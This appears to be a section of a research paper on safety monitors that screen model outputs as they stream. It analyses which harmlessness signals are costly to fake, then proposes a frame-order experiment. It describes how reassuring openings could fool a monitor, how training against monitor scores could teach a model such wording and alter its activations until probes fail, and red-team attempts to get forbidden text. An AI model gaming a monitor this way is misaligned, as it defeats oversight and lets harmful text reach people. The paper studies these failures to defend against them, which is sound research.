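A costly signal can separate them if it costs one group more than the other. For example, a maker of reliable fridges can afford a ten-year warranty that would ruin a maker of bad ones. Let $g$ be what someone gains when the monitor lets a text through, and let $c_B$ and $c_H$ be the cost of the signal to people who want harmless and harmful texts. If the gain is the same for both, only the first group will find the signal worthwhile when

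$$c_B < g < c_H.$$

A statement of purpose fails this test because it takes almost no effort for either a student or an attacker to write one. A limit on content can pass it. For example, a security lesson that works only on a practice site still teaches the student but leaves out the part an attacker could use. A plan in a hidden channel can also pass if the service withholds any text that breaks the promised limits, since without enforcement a harmful text could come with the same plan.

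Fiction offers fewer signals of harmlessness that would hinder someone who wants to misuse the text. Somebody who wants to frighten a neighbour needs only the threatening letter from a story, so it doesn't matter to them if an inspector appears in the next sentence. Activations are harder to imitate than words because users can't write them directly, but users can still affect them through the request. Developers would have to remeasure the likelihood ratio from time to time, whichever signal they chose.

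### What the writing could lose

If every answer about a drug, a weapon or a crime began by stating its purpose, users would soon skip the first lines, as they skip legal notices. Medical answers would be harmed least, because readers often need the treatment first. Security lessons would be harder to follow if the repair came first, and fiction would be harmed most, because the opening would give away the surprise.

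A hidden plan avoids the spoiler but delays the answer. At 80 tokens a second, a 60-token plan adds three-quarters of a second before the first word appears, even for a harmless request such as a cake recipe. A service could limit plans to requests on sensitive subjects, but then the monitor would have to identify those requests.

A greater danger is that, if developers reward the model whenever a text passes, it will learn to use any wording that lowers the monitor's score, including on harmful texts. Reassuring openings would then spread to those texts, and the likelihood ratio would move towards 1 even if no user was trying to deceive anyone. The same training could also change the model's activations until a probe no longer worked. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's scores out of the writing model's training, but they would then have to teach frame order another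 way, such as with examples written by people.

Ri and colleagues found that most methods that try to make models deliberate about safety pushed them towards refusing harmless requests and reduced the few signs that deliberation affected the outcome.

### An experiment on frame order

To test whether putting the frame first helps, researchers could collect 1,000 harmless texts of each kind, such as medical advice or crime fiction. Each text would have a frame of one or two sentences that makes sense at the start or the end. Readers would judge both versions, and the researchers would drop any text whose label changed when the frame moved.

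The same monitor would then judge both versions at the same threshold, first piece by piece and then whole. If the frame works, putting it first will lower the streaming false-alarm rate and hardly change the full-text rate. A third version should open with a neutral sentence of the same length, to test whether any harmless opening has the same effect. Half the requests should mention the purpose and half should not, because the frame may not help when the request already provides it.

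The researchers would also attach the same frames, word for word, at the start or end of harmful texts, and would measure recall on these framed texts. If the harmful texts had no frame, the experiment couldn't detect a monitor that lets through anything with a reassuring opening.

Suppose that moving the frame to the front cuts false alarms from 12 to 4 per cent. If recall on the framed harmful texts drops only from 90 to 89 per cent, the monitor has become better at distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones, but if recall drops to 60 per cent, it has mostly become less likely to flag any text. Raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms. To compare the two methods, the researchers would leave the frame at the end, raise the threshold until false alarms reach 4 per cent, and measure recall again. If recall is then 80 per cent, moving the frame is worthwhile if it gives 89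 per cent and harmful if it gives 60. The researchers should count how many harmful texts the monitor catches by the end of the first harmful sentence as well as by the end of the text, because a frame might only delay detection.

A thousand texts would be enough to detect an effect of this size, because each text is compared with itself. If the monitor flags 9 per cent of the texts only when the frame comes last and another 1 per cent only when it comes first, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

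In a second round, testers who know that frames help would try to obtain forbidden text in a closed setting. The share of the resulting harmful texts that carry a frame, compared with the share of harmless texts that do, would give a more realistic likelihood ratio than one based on texts from people who had no reason to add a frame. Separate readers who don't know the experiment's purpose would rate both versions of the harmless texts for clarity and the stories for suspense.
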